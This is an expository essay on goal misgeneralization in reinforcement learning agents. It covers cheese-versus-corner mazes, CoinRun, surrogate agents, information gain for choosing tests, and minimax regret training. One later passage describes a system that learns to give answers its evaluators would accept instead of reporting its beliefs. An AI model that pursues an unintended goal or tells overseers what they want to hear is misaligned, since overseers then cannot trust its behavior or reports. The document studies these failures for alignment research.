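# Different policies from the same reward: how the spread among surrogate agents should enter the choice of tests for an AI agent's goal

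## Predicting behavior from a supposed goal by training a stand-in agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Over many millions of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The environment can be a video game, a simulated robot or a maze. Researchers who study what agents pursue often choose mazes because it is easy to see where the agent is heading.

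Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the standard definitions. A reward function, or goal, assigns a number to each combination of a state, an action taken there and the state that follows. A policy gives the probability that an agent will take each available action in each situation, so the same policy can act differently on two visits to the same spot. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with each reward counting slightly less for every step of delay. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often each comes up, such as the different layouts in a maze game.

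Most modern agents are neural networks, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the weights start at random values, the program picks mazes at random, and the agent draws its actions from the probabilities in its policy. The computer generates all of this randomness from one starting number, called the seed. Running the same code with the same seed produces nearly the same agent. Changing the seed produces different weights, which may or may not change the agent's behavior.

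### The CoinRun experiment

High reward in training does not show what an agent will pursue elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents what Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe as the first empirical demonstrations of this. The plainest uses a game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the researchers put the coin at the right-hand end of every level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

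They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the one that training rewarded. The term comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which also gives an example of a failure that doesn't count. When the researchers flipped one agent's input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That was an ordinary loss of skill, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its skill but went to the wrong place.

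More varied training helps, though the amount of variety needed seems to depend on the environment. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement in CoinRun once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid worlds, and in two of them agents given standard training kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the levels broke the pattern.

When the agent runs past the coin, it could be trying to move right or to reach the end wall. Both goals fit its behavior equally well in every ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it, but theirs went through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides learning, gave its highest estimates at the wall, so a forecast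 of the agent's behavior based on the critic would have been wrong.

### Cheese or corner

The running example is a maze version of the experiment, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese that always lies in the top left corner during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this setup. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent with the cheese in the top right corner, and it kept walking to that corner after they moved the cheese.

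The target agent has trained on such mazes and now reaches the cheese every time, but nobody knows yet what its goal is. The two candidate goals are "cheese", which gives 1 point for reaching the cheese, and "corner", which gives 1 point for reaching the top left corner for the first time. In the training mazes, the same moves earn both rewards at the same moment, so the agent's behavior there fits both goals. The natural test is to move the cheese and see where the agent goes.

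Moving the cheese doesn't always produce a useful test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze non-distinguishing when every policy that is best for reaching the corner is also best for reaching the cheese. If the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner reaches the cheese on the way, so the investigator can't tell which goal it has.

Watching the target agent in more of its training mazes cannot replace a test of this kind. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang et al., 2020) compares two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. Agent A had trained only on mazes in which the type of floor, grass or sand, showed which side the pill was on. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and side. In A's kind of maze, both agents found the pill about 99% of the time. When the researchers set the pill's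 side independently of the floor, agent B still went left for a pill on the left 99.6% of the time, but agent A did so only 53.6% of the time because it had been following the floor.

### The procedure

In the T-maze the investigators could simply guess at a good test. With a more complicated agent, or a longer list of possible goals, it may be far from obvious what an agent with a given goal would do in a new situation. One way to find out is to make such an agent and watch it. An agent that an investigator trains on a candidate goal, in order to predict what an agent with that goal would do, is a surrogate. The steps are these:

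1. List the candidate goals and give each a probability. For the mouse, "cheese" and "corner" get one half each.
2. Train a surrogate on each goal.
3. Run the surrogates on many possible tests, here mazes with the cheese in various places, and record how often each outcome occurs.
4. Pick a test on which the surrogates behave differently.
5. Run the target agent on that test.
6. Raise the probability of the goals whose surrogates did what the target agent did, and lower the others, by Bayes' rule: multiply each goal's probability by the frequency with which its surrogate produced the observed outcome, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

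If the cheese surrogate goes to the displaced cheese in 90% of runs and the corner surrogate does so in 10%, and the target agent goes to the cheese, the probability that its goal is the cheese rises from 50% to 90%.

One could skip the training in step 2 and calculate what a reward-seeking agent should do. Langosco and colleagues mention both options when they define the probability of a path through the environment given a reward. One can use a formula under which a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward grows, or train an agent on the reward and record the paths it takes. They add that training is intractable in practice, and a single training run took them about 30 hours on a graphics processor. Work on inferring the reward that an expert pursues has used calculation. For example, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses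 the starting point from which to watch the expert, and predicts the expert's path from estimates of the long-run value of each action.

The argument for training a surrogate is that real agents have tendencies that no reward function contains. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, going by color over shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and found that shape generally counted for more than color. The two results don't contradict each other, because the objects and mazes differed. Nobody could have derived either result from the reward, which was given for reaching an object that had both the color and the shape. A surrogate with the same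 kind of network and the same training algorithm as the target agent has some chance of sharing its tendencies.

Step 2 also leaves open which mazes the surrogates should train on. If the cheese is in the corner in every maze, the two rewards are identical, and the "cheese" and "corner" surrogates are in effect trained the same way. A surrogate can show what going after the cheese looks like only if its training includes mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, as agent B's training in the T-maze included every combination of floor and pill. The drawback is that its training history then differs from the target agent's.

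### How much a test can be expected to reveal

Step 4 needs a measure of how useful a test will be before anyone runs the target agent on it. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that a test is predicted to bring. In their survey *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) credit the idea to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses it to choose which environments to show the person writing a reward function.

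Uncertainty here means entropy. For a yes/no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5, a fair coin. Now let the question be whether the mouse reaches the cheese before the corner. Write p for the probability of "yes" if the goal is "cheese" and q for the probability if it is "corner". With the two goals equally likely, the overall prediction is the average of p and q, and the expected information gain is

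h((p + q)/2) − (h(p) + h(q))/2.

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how unsure the investigator is about what the target agent will do. The second is the average entropy of the two separate predictions, which measures how unsure the investigator would remain even after learning the goal. Only the difference between them reflects uncertainty about the goal. Huan and colleagues show that this difference always equals the average drop in uncertainty about the hypotheses, so the investigator can calculate either one.

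Suppose the cheese surrogate always goes to the cheese and the corner surrogate never does, so p = 1 and q = 0. The averaged prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each surrogate's own prediction has an entropy of 0. The test therefore gives 1 bit of information, which is all the uncertainty there was, so one run decides between the goals.

If the surrogates are equally likely to reach the cheese, p equals q, the two terms are equal, and the test is worth 0 bits. This happens when both always reach it, as in the training mazes, and also when both reach it half the time. In the second case the investigator cannot predict what the target agent will do, but observing it gives no evidence about its goal. A test with an unpredictable outcome is therefore not necessarily a good one.

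Most tests fall in between. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the gain is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. The T-maze figures give less. If agents A and B stand for the hypotheses "follows the floor" and "follows the pill", then p = 0.996 and q = 0.536 for turning left toward a pill on the left, and the gain is about 0.27 bits. It is smaller because the floor varied at random, so in some of those mazes it pointed to the pill and both agents went the same way. An investigator who kept only the mazes where floor and pill disagree would learn more from each run.

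The calculation covers only the hypotheses on the list. Huan and colleagues point out that this way of choosing between models assumes the true one is among them. If the mouse heads for the upper wall, the procedure will still divide all the probability between "cheese" and "corner". The CoinRun agent, which could be moving right or going to the wall, shows how easily a further explanation can turn up.

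### One surrogate per goal

The formula depends entirely on p and q, which come from the surrogates. The procedure treats the cheese surrogate's behavior as what an agent with the goal "cheese" does, but training on a reward is a random process. Langosco and colleagues define the probability of a path produced by training an agent and then running it, so it includes the randomness in both steps. An investigator who trains one surrogate has only one sample of the randomness in training, however many times that surrogate runs through the maze.

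A second surrogate, trained the same way with another seed, may act differently. Shah and colleagues describe how two settings of a network's weights can both do well in training but behave differently in the test, and how random effects such as the initial weights partly determine which one a training run reaches. For a given reward, many policies typically score within a small margin of the best possible.

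In the maze, the first cheese surrogate might always go to the displaced cheese and the corner surrogate never. The investigator expects 1 bit of information from the test, runs the target agent, sees it walk to the corner, and rules out "cheese". A second cheese surrogate that did just as well in training might find the displaced cheese only half the time and otherwise go to the corner. If the investigator uses that surrogate instead, the expected information is 0.31 bits, and "cheese" still has a probability of one third after the target agent walks to the corner.

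Langosco and colleagues report that the misgeneralization they saw was consistent across several training seeds. This is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns the broad pattern, not the frequencies that go into the formula. Brown and Young trained 298 agents on different sequences of goals with one seed each, which they list as a limitation. They argue that having many similar training sequences partly makes up for it. An investigator with one cheese surrogate and one corner surrogate has no similar training runs to compare, and so cannot tell how much of the difference between the two comes from the goals and how much from the seeds.

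## Why one reward leaves many policies equally good

A new seed can change an agent's behavior only where the reward and the training don't determine it. This happens when several actions are equally good, when a situation never comes up in training, when a mistake is so rare that it barely lowers the expected reward, or when training stops before it finds the best policy. These four cases affect a test differently.

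### Ties

A mouse starts in the bottom right cell of an open 5 by 5 grid, with cheese in the top left cell. The shortest routes take eight moves, four left and four up in any order, so there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 of them. All 70 reach the cheese on the eighth move, so they earn the same reward no matter how much it shrinks with delay.

Policies far outnumber routes because a policy specifies a move for every cell, including those the mouse doesn't pass through. In 16 of the 25 cells, both left and up bring the mouse closer to the cheese. If the mouse always makes the same move in a given cell, it can use either one in each of those 16 cells, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally good policies. If it can also choose between the two moves at random, with any probabilities, the number is infinite.

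The advantage of an action is how much total reward changes if the agent takes that action once and then acts optimally, compared with acting optimally throughout. It is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) shows that a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it gives probability only to actions with zero advantage. The policy remains optimal however it divides the probability among those actions.

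A tiny change in the reward can break an exact tie. If the mouse lost a thousandth of a point for crossing one particular cell, only the routes that avoid that cell would still be optimal. But the other routes would score at most a thousandth of a point less, which is too little to affect training much.

### Situations that never come up in training

A policy's average reward is a sum over situations and actions, where each term is the reward multiplied by how often the agent is in that situation and takes that action. If the agent never enters a situation, the terms for that situation are zero, so changing the policy there doesn't change the average reward. The condition on advantages therefore constrains the agent only in situations it can reach. If the cheese is in the corner in every training maze, an agent with a perfect training score could do anything in a maze where the cheese is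 somewhere else.

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a problem simple enough to show exactly how one reward leaves many policies equally good. An agent has to bring a system to rest at zero. In a small version, the state is a pair of numbers, and the action is another pair that the system adds to the state. The policy is a table of four numbers that turns each state into an action, and the penalty is the sum of the state's squared distances from zero over the run.

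Suppose every training run starts at (1, 0). The best response is (−1, 0), which brings the system to zero in one step. That response fixes two of the four numbers in the table. The other two determine what the agent does at (0, 1), where training never starts. One policy could bring the system to zero from there, another could leave it in place, and another could push it twice as far from zero. All three have a perfect score in training.

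Training still produces only one of these policies. Razin and colleagues study policy gradient, a method that repeatedly adjusts the policy's numbers in the direction that lowers the cost. They show that it changes the agent's response only along directions that the system passes through during training, so the response along any other direction stays at its starting value. In the example, if the table starts out as all zeros, the trained agent does nothing at (0, 1). If the starting values are random, the trained agent's response there is random too.

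Every state the system passes through counts, including those after the starting point. Razin and colleagues also construct a system that moves the state from one axis to the next on its own, so training from a single starting point teaches the agent to handle the others. With two dimensions and a horizon of eight steps, their bound limits the agent's excess cost from the unseen start to 4% of that of a policy that does nothing there. They saw similar effects in experiments with neural networks and nonlinear systems.

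### Mistakes that cost almost nothing

Suppose a policy is optimal except in some region of situations, where it behaves arbitrarily. Let p be the probability that an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, enters the region. Let G be the most reward that can be at stake once it does. Until the agent enters the region, it does exactly what the optimal policy does, so the two earn the same on average in episodes that stay outside. In the remaining episodes, the policy loses at most G. Its average loss is therefore at most

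p × G.

With p = 0.001 and G = 10, the loss is at most 0.01 per episode. In CoinRun, that would be 0.1% of a perfect score. There is a 37% chance that the agent never enters the region in 1,000 evaluation episodes, in which case the evaluation cannot detect the flaw.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for goal misgeneralization. Suppose rewards are scaled so that an episode earns between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training mazes can separate the two goals. A mouse that always heads for the corner then falls at most α short of the best average reward. If training can return any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can return this mouse. On new mazes, if a share β can separate the goals, with more than C of the cheese reward at stake in each, a corner-seeking policy can fall more than β × C short of the best.

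The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is. That likelihood depends in practice on the tendencies of the training algorithm, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out. Two of their grid worlds needed 10% pattern-breaking levels, which suggests that the effective margin can be fairly wide.

Mistakes in rare mazes have little effect on the training score only because ordinary training averages over all mazes. The same paper considers training in which an adversary picks the mazes where the agent does worst compared with the best policy. A policy within ε of the best possible score under this rule is also within ε of the best on any mixture of mazes. This rules out a mouse that ignores the cheese, provided that ignoring it lowers the score by more than ε. The result assumes that training can include the relevant mazes and that the reward is correct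 in them. The practical versions of the method reduced misgeneralization in the experiments but did not always prevent it. They also can't help an investigator whose target agent someone else has already trained in the ordinary way.

### Where training stops

Training runs for a limited time and searches only among policies that the agent's network can represent. Write V* for the best average reward of any policy, V_F for the best that the network can achieve, and V(π) for the average reward of the trained agent π. Then

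V* − V(π) = (V* − V_F) + (V_F − V(π)).

The term V* − V_F is the loss due to the limits of the network, and V_F − V(π) is the loss due to the limits of the search.

The network's limits can make several policies equally good even when only one would be best without those limits. Suppose the network cannot tell apart two equally common junctions, one with the cheese on the left and one with the cheese on the right. Turning toward the cheese is best at each junction, but an agent that always turns left and an agent that always turns right each find it half the time, and no policy open to this network does better.

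The policy that training reaches depends on the policy it started from, even in an idealized case with unlimited time. Müller and Cayci study natural policy gradient, a training method that scales each adjustment by how much it changes the agent's behavior, in a continuous form and on problems small enough to write the policy out as a table. The policy converges to an optimal one, and if several are optimal, to the one that differs least from the starting policy. Two runs that start from different policies can therefore end at different optimal policies. Real training stops earlier, at a point that also depends on which mazes came up and which actions the agent happened to try.

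### The near-optimal set and the Rashomon effect

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, give a definition that covers all of these cases. The near-optimal set consists of the policies in a class F whose average reward is within ε of the best possible:

{π in F : V* − V(π) ≤ ε}.

At ε = 0, the set contains the tied policies and those that differ only in situations that training never reaches. A larger ε adds policies that fail in rare situations and those that were not fully trained, as long as they fall short by no more than ε.

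The class F can be all policies, all deterministic policies, or only the policies that a particular training pipeline produces. The class of all policies includes one that makes a mouse find the cheese perfectly in training and walk in circles in every other maze, but a real training run is unlikely to produce it. For surrogates, the relevant class is the policies that the target agent's training could have produced. Even then, the set shows only which policies are possible, and the frequencies p and q in the expected information gain also depend on how often training produces each one. Shihab and colleagues instead use the set to prove that identifying which policy one is facing can take very many queries.

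In machine learning, the existence of many models that score about equally well is called the Rashomon effect. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, trace the term to a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman and to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, known for its conflicting accounts of one event. They class the choice of a random seed as arbitrary, meaning that the developer learns its effect only by training the model and evaluating it. A closely related idea in image and language models is underspecification, where a training procedure can return many models that score alike in training but behave differently elsewhere.

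A large set of near-optimal policies can still differ little in behavior. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 neural networks on classification tasks, varying one source of randomness at a time. When they varied the starting weights, fewer networks often came close to the best score, but those that did often disagreed more about individual cases. Varying the order of the data, or which units were temporarily switched off during training, generally gave more near-optimal networks that agreed better with each other. These were classifiers, not agents, but the open grid similarly has 65,536 optimal policies without random choices, all of which end at the cheese.

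Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use the term more narrowly, for policies that learned from the same data and behave identically but differ internally. They contrast this with the ordinary case of several optimal policies, which typically take different actions or visit different states.

They used a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 networks, each with its own seed, to copy it. Then they worked out every state that each network's policy could reach. Of the 100 networks, 82 completed all five jobs with certainty and behaved identically, while the other 18 failed at least some of the time. The 82 did not all rank their inputs, such as fuel and position, in the same order of importance.

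Gross and colleagues then took five of the policies that behaved identically but had different rankings, and increased the number of jobs. At seven jobs, two of the five never finished, one always finished, and the other two finished with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.94. The policy that all five had learned to imitate still finished every time, even at ten jobs. Ties between moves cannot explain the divergence, because the training data gave one move for every state of the five-job task. The policies probably diverged because the longer tasks contain situations absent from the five-job task. The experiment shows that policies with identical behavior in training can behave differently later. It is weak evidence about how much they usually differ, because it covers only one small environment and the networks learned by imitation instead of from a reward.

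### Why an entropy bonus leaves one best policy

Many training methods give the agent a bonus for being unpredictable, so that it keeps exploring. In this approach, called entropy regularization, the agent gets the reward plus λ times the entropy of its choice of action at each step, where λ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus breaks ties. If going left and going up are equally good, every way of splitting the probability between them earns the same reward. If both also lead to the same future bonus, the even split earns the largest total bonus, so it is the only best policy.

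The same reasoning works in general. In each state, the agent maximizes the sum of two terms. The expected reward changes in a straight line as probability moves from one action to another, and the entropy follows a curve that bends downward everywhere. A sum of this kind has exactly one maximum. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write it as

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ).

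Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the total reward and bonus that the agent can expect after taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. The appendix of *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the result from entropy to any strongly convex penalty on the policy, meaning one whose curvature never falls below some fixed positive amount.

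In the 5-by-5 grid, suppose each move carries a small penalty, with no discounting for delay. As the bonus weight λ shrinks toward zero, the single best policy approaches one that makes all 70 shortest routes equally likely. This requires uneven odds in some cells. One cell to the left of the start, 35 shortest routes remain, of which 15 go left and 20 go up, so the mouse goes left with probability 3/7. A small bonus also reduces the reward very little. Müller and Cayci show that this loss falls exponentially as λ shrinks, whereas the standard earlier bound fell only in proportion to λ.

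But this uniqueness holds for a problem solved exactly in every state, and a neural network learns only from the episodes it goes through. With the bonus, as Cao and colleagues note, the best policy gives every action some probability, so the agent eventually reaches every reachable cell in its training mazes. But mazes outside the training distribution add no reward or bonus to the training score, so what the network does there depends on its starting weights and on how it generalizes from the mazes it has seen. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, state that the optimal policy for a fixed reward is unique. Yet when they infer a reward from an expert's policy, they count a reward as compatible if its policy matches the expert's in the states that the expert visits.

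An investigator could skip the surrogates and apply the formula directly in the test maze, which would give one value of p for "cheese" and one value of q for "corner". This would remove the differences among surrogates, but it would assume that the target agent follows the formula in a maze it has never seen.

### The reverse problem: many rewards for one policy

Research on inferring goals from behavior has focused more on the reverse ambiguity, in which a single policy fits many rewards. An entropy bonus does not remove this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that for any policy that gives every action some probability, one can choose the long-run value of each state freely and then find exactly one reward that fits both. In a grid with 25 cells and four actions, a reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy provides only 75 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each cell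 add up to 1, so 25 remain free, one for each cell.

Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, determines its reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to check for this by computing the rank of a matrix. They also find cases where no number of experts is enough to determine the reward, such as when part of the environment, like the weather, changes on its own and the agent can't influence it.

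Moving the cheese in the maze creates a second environment, which helps when several rewards could explain the same policy. It does not address the problem of several policies for one reward. The results on two environments assume that the agent acts optimally for the same reward, including the entropy bonus, in both. An agent trained in one environment and new to the other may not do so.

### What the goal itself leaves open in a test

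Suppose the test is the open grid, with the mouse in the bottom right cell and the cheese now in the center. A mouse with the goal "cheese" goes to the center. A mouse with the goal "corner" can take any of the 70 shortest routes to the top left, and 36 of them pass through the center, since there are 6 ways to get there and 6 ways to go on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such a maze "possibly" distinguishing, because some of the best policies for the corner reach the cheese on the way and others miss it.

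The choice of surrogate then determines how useful the test appears. If the corner surrogate always follows one route and that route crosses the center, the expected information gain is 0 bits. If its route avoids the center, the gain is 1 bit. If it picks among the 70 routes at random, the gain is about 0.30 bits. More training would not bring these surrogates into agreement, because each is already optimal at reaching the corner. They would agree on a different test, in which the mouse starts in the center and the cheese is in the bottom right cell, because no shortest route to the corner then passes the cheese.

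In the other cases, the goal does determine the best action in the test, but the trained agent fails to take it. If the goal is cheese, the best action is to walk to the displaced cheese. If a cheese surrogate walks to the corner instead, its training included too little displaced cheese, or none, or stopped too early. More varied training would make such surrogates behave more alike.

A tie in training can also affect what a surrogate does later. If every training maze lets the mouse begin by going either left or up, one surrogate may settle on left and another on up. In a test maze where the way up is a dead end, the goal "cheese" allows only the left route, but the surrogate that learned to go up may still do so because of its training.

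## Being trained on a reward and pursuing it are different hypotheses

A surrogate that learned to find cheese may walk to the corner in a test maze. Whether that behavior is a correct prediction or a mistake depends on which claim about the target agent the surrogate represents. "The goal is cheese" can mean that the target learned from the cheese reward (the training hypothesis) or that it also goes after cheese in new mazes (the pursuit hypothesis).

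Suppose an investigator trains ten surrogates on the cheese reward and ten on the corner reward, in mazes where the cheese is usually but not always in the corner. In a test maze where the cheese has been moved away from the corner, eight of the cheese-trained surrogates go to the cheese and two go to the corner. Eight of the corner-trained surrogates go to the corner and two go to the cheese. These numbers are invented, and real rates vary a good deal.

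Under the training hypothesis, the prediction should include all ten cheese-trained surrogates. Two of them went to the corner, and the same training may have produced a target that does too. The predicted probability of going to the cheese is therefore 0.8 for an agent trained on the cheese reward and 0.2 for one trained on the corner reward.

Under the pursuit hypothesis, the same two surrogates count as errors. An agent that pursues the cheese and can find its way there goes to it, and an agent that pursues the corner doesn't, so the predicted probabilities of going to the cheese are 1 and 0. Using 0.8 would mix in agents that pursue something else.

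The two readings are connected. The chance that an agent goes to the cheese after learning from a reward R is

P(to cheese | learned from R) = Σ_G P(to cheese | pursues G) × P(pursues G | learned from R),

where the sum runs over the goals G that the agent might have ended up with. For the cheese reward this gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Keeping the two questions apart produces four possibilities. If both rewards are equally likely beforehand and the target then walks to the corner, their probabilities change as follows.

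| The target learned from | and pursues | Before the test | After it walks to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheese | cheese | 0.4 | 0 |
| cheese | corner | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| corner | cheese | 0.1 | 0 |
| corner | corner | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The investigator now knows that the target pursues the corner and has fairly good evidence that it was trained on the corner reward. The second row is goal misgeneralization, which an investigator can't represent using only one of the readings.

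Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, formally define goal misgeneralization as a case where an agent acts like a maximizer of the intended reward R in training but not in test, and like a maximizer of some other reward R′ in both. Here the hypothesis about what the agent was trained on concerns R, while the hypothesis about what it pursues concerns R′.

We can define pursuit more or less strictly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an agent robustly capable if its policy stays optimal under every change to its environment. A mouse that wants the cheese but gets lost in one unusual maze does not meet that standard, though most people would still say that it pursues cheese.

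### Recognizing a surrogate that misgeneralized

The investigator chose the surrogate's reward, so they can score the surrogate on it in the test maze. The score alone can mislead, because walls may cut off the cheese completely, and then no mouse can earn anything. Some of the mazes Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in their evaluations were unsolvable in this way. A better measure is regret, the best average reward any policy could earn in the maze minus the reward the surrogate earns.

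In the maze, the cheese is worth 1 point and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.999. The best score is therefore 0.999^(d−1), where d is the length of the shortest path. If the cheese is six moves away, the best score is 0.995, and a surrogate that walks to the corner and stays there has a regret of 0.995. But a surrogate that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese on move 40 scores 0.962, for a regret of 0.033. With a regret cutoff of 0.1, this surrogate would count as a cheese-seeker, so the investigator has to look at the route as well as the score.

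Computing the best score is easy in a small maze but quickly gets harder in more complex environments. In a second environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to compare 21,600 orders of collection for each maze. If nobody can compute the best score, one substitute is the highest score any run has reached in that maze. But in the worst case, when every surrogate ignores the cheese, the highest score is 0 and all of them wrongly appear to have no regret.

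None of this works on the target agent itself, because its goal is what the investigator is trying to find out.

### Lost competence or a different goal

High regret shows that a surrogate failed to do what its reward favors, but not whether it got lost or was heading somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how well their agents did in ordinary mazes, and scored the agents' behavior in the test mazes by the goal of reaching the corner. Agents that missed the cheese did well on both measures, so they were competent but going to the wrong place.

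The second check works only if someone has written down the other goal. In the environment with keys and chests, the researchers found this difficult, so they counted the keys the mouse was carrying instead. A surrogate that pursues a goal nobody has listed will score badly on every listed reward and look as if it has no goal.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since an agent can collect a fair amount of reward without pursuing it. Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. They also saw the agent jumping against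 the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. So it helps to compare a surrogate's score with both the best possible score and the score of an agent that ignores the reward.

Sometimes competence and goal are hard to separate even in principle. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. Better estimates reduce failures of both competence and goal, because estimating takes skill and the estimate affects which target the agent chooses. A mouse that wrongly judges the cheese to be out of reach, and goes to the corner instead, has made an error of skill that looks like a different goal. Putting the cheese a few steps away in an open room would help tell the two apart. If the mouse still walks to the corner, a misjudged route is a poor explanation.

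### Keeping, discarding or preventing them

**Keeping them** is right for the training hypothesis, provided that the surrogates' training resembles the target's, but it doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing. If the cheese was in the corner in every training maze, both sets of surrogates will probably go to the corner even when the cheese is moved, so moving the cheese will look like a useless test, judging by their frequencies. It is useless for finding out which reward the target was trained on, since the two rewards were identical in training, but it is useful for finding out whether the target is heading for the cheese or the corner.

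An investigator interested in whether the agent pursues the reward can drop every surrogate that has high regret in the test maze. In the example, this restores the predictions of 1 and 0. It can take little computing time. A training run for the cheese maze took Abdel Sadek and colleagues about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. If 8 in 10 surrogates survive, getting ten takes 12 or 13 runs. If only 1 in 10 survives, it takes about 100 runs, or 67 hours.

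The more serious problem is that a filter that keeps only the surrogates that do what the reward favors in the test maze is circular. It fixes the prediction before any training, and a shortest-path calculation would have given the same answer with less work. The filter also removes the ordinary mistakes of trained networks, which were the reason for training surrogates. If the target pursues the cheese but sometimes takes a wrong turn, a predicted probability of 1 means that a single wrong turn rules out the true goal.

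A milder filter drops only the surrogates that do well on another candidate's reward and keeps those that get lost. Suppose 7 of the 10 cheese-trained surrogates reach the cheese, 2 go to the corner and 1 wanders. Dropping the 2 that go to the corner leaves a prediction of 7/8, or 0.875, which allows for a cheese-seeking agent sometimes getting lost. This filter depends on telling surrogates that get lost from those that pursue something else, which is difficult for the reasons already described.

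Filtering on other mazes avoids the circularity, but the surrogates that pass may still fail in the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze layout and found that some of their agents had blind spots, positions where they failed although they did well elsewhere.

The investigator can prevent the surrogates' failures in the test maze by computing the best policy for it directly or by training the surrogates on similar mazes. Computing the policy leaves out the failings of real networks, as the filter does. Training on similar mazes gives the surrogates experience that the target lacks, so they no longer represent the training hypothesis.

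Extra training doesn't guarantee competence either. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent further on CoinRun levels with moved coins, using a reward that their algorithm had inferred and a human had picked from two options. The agent still got the coin in only 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the result comes from the company that developed it.

Prevention also needs a reward that is correct in the test situations. Such a reward is easy to specify for cheese, but Friedl and colleagues describe a harder case. A system answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check an answer about temperature, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so no reward can depend on it directly. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behavior alone is certain to produce a system that reports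 its own beliefs, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept. An investigator who wanted one surrogate that reports its beliefs and another that gives acceptable answers could not be sure of having trained the first.

### Training against the worst maze

Adding test-like mazes to the training works only if the investigator thinks of the right ones. In the adversarial training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a program instead picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. The aim is minimax regret, meaning a policy whose worst-case regret is as small as possible.

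Minimizing worst-case regret rules out a corner-seeking mouse, which ordinary training can produce. A policy's regret on any mixture of mazes is at most its regret on the worst mixture. Because the mouse sees the whole maze, one policy can act optimally in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret at most ε on every mixture. Conversely, any policy with regret at most ε on every mixture solves the minimax-regret problem to within ε.

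The adversary has to maximize regret, because one that minimized the agent's reward could choose mazes where walls block off the cheese. Every policy scores 0 in those mazes, so the agent would learn nothing.

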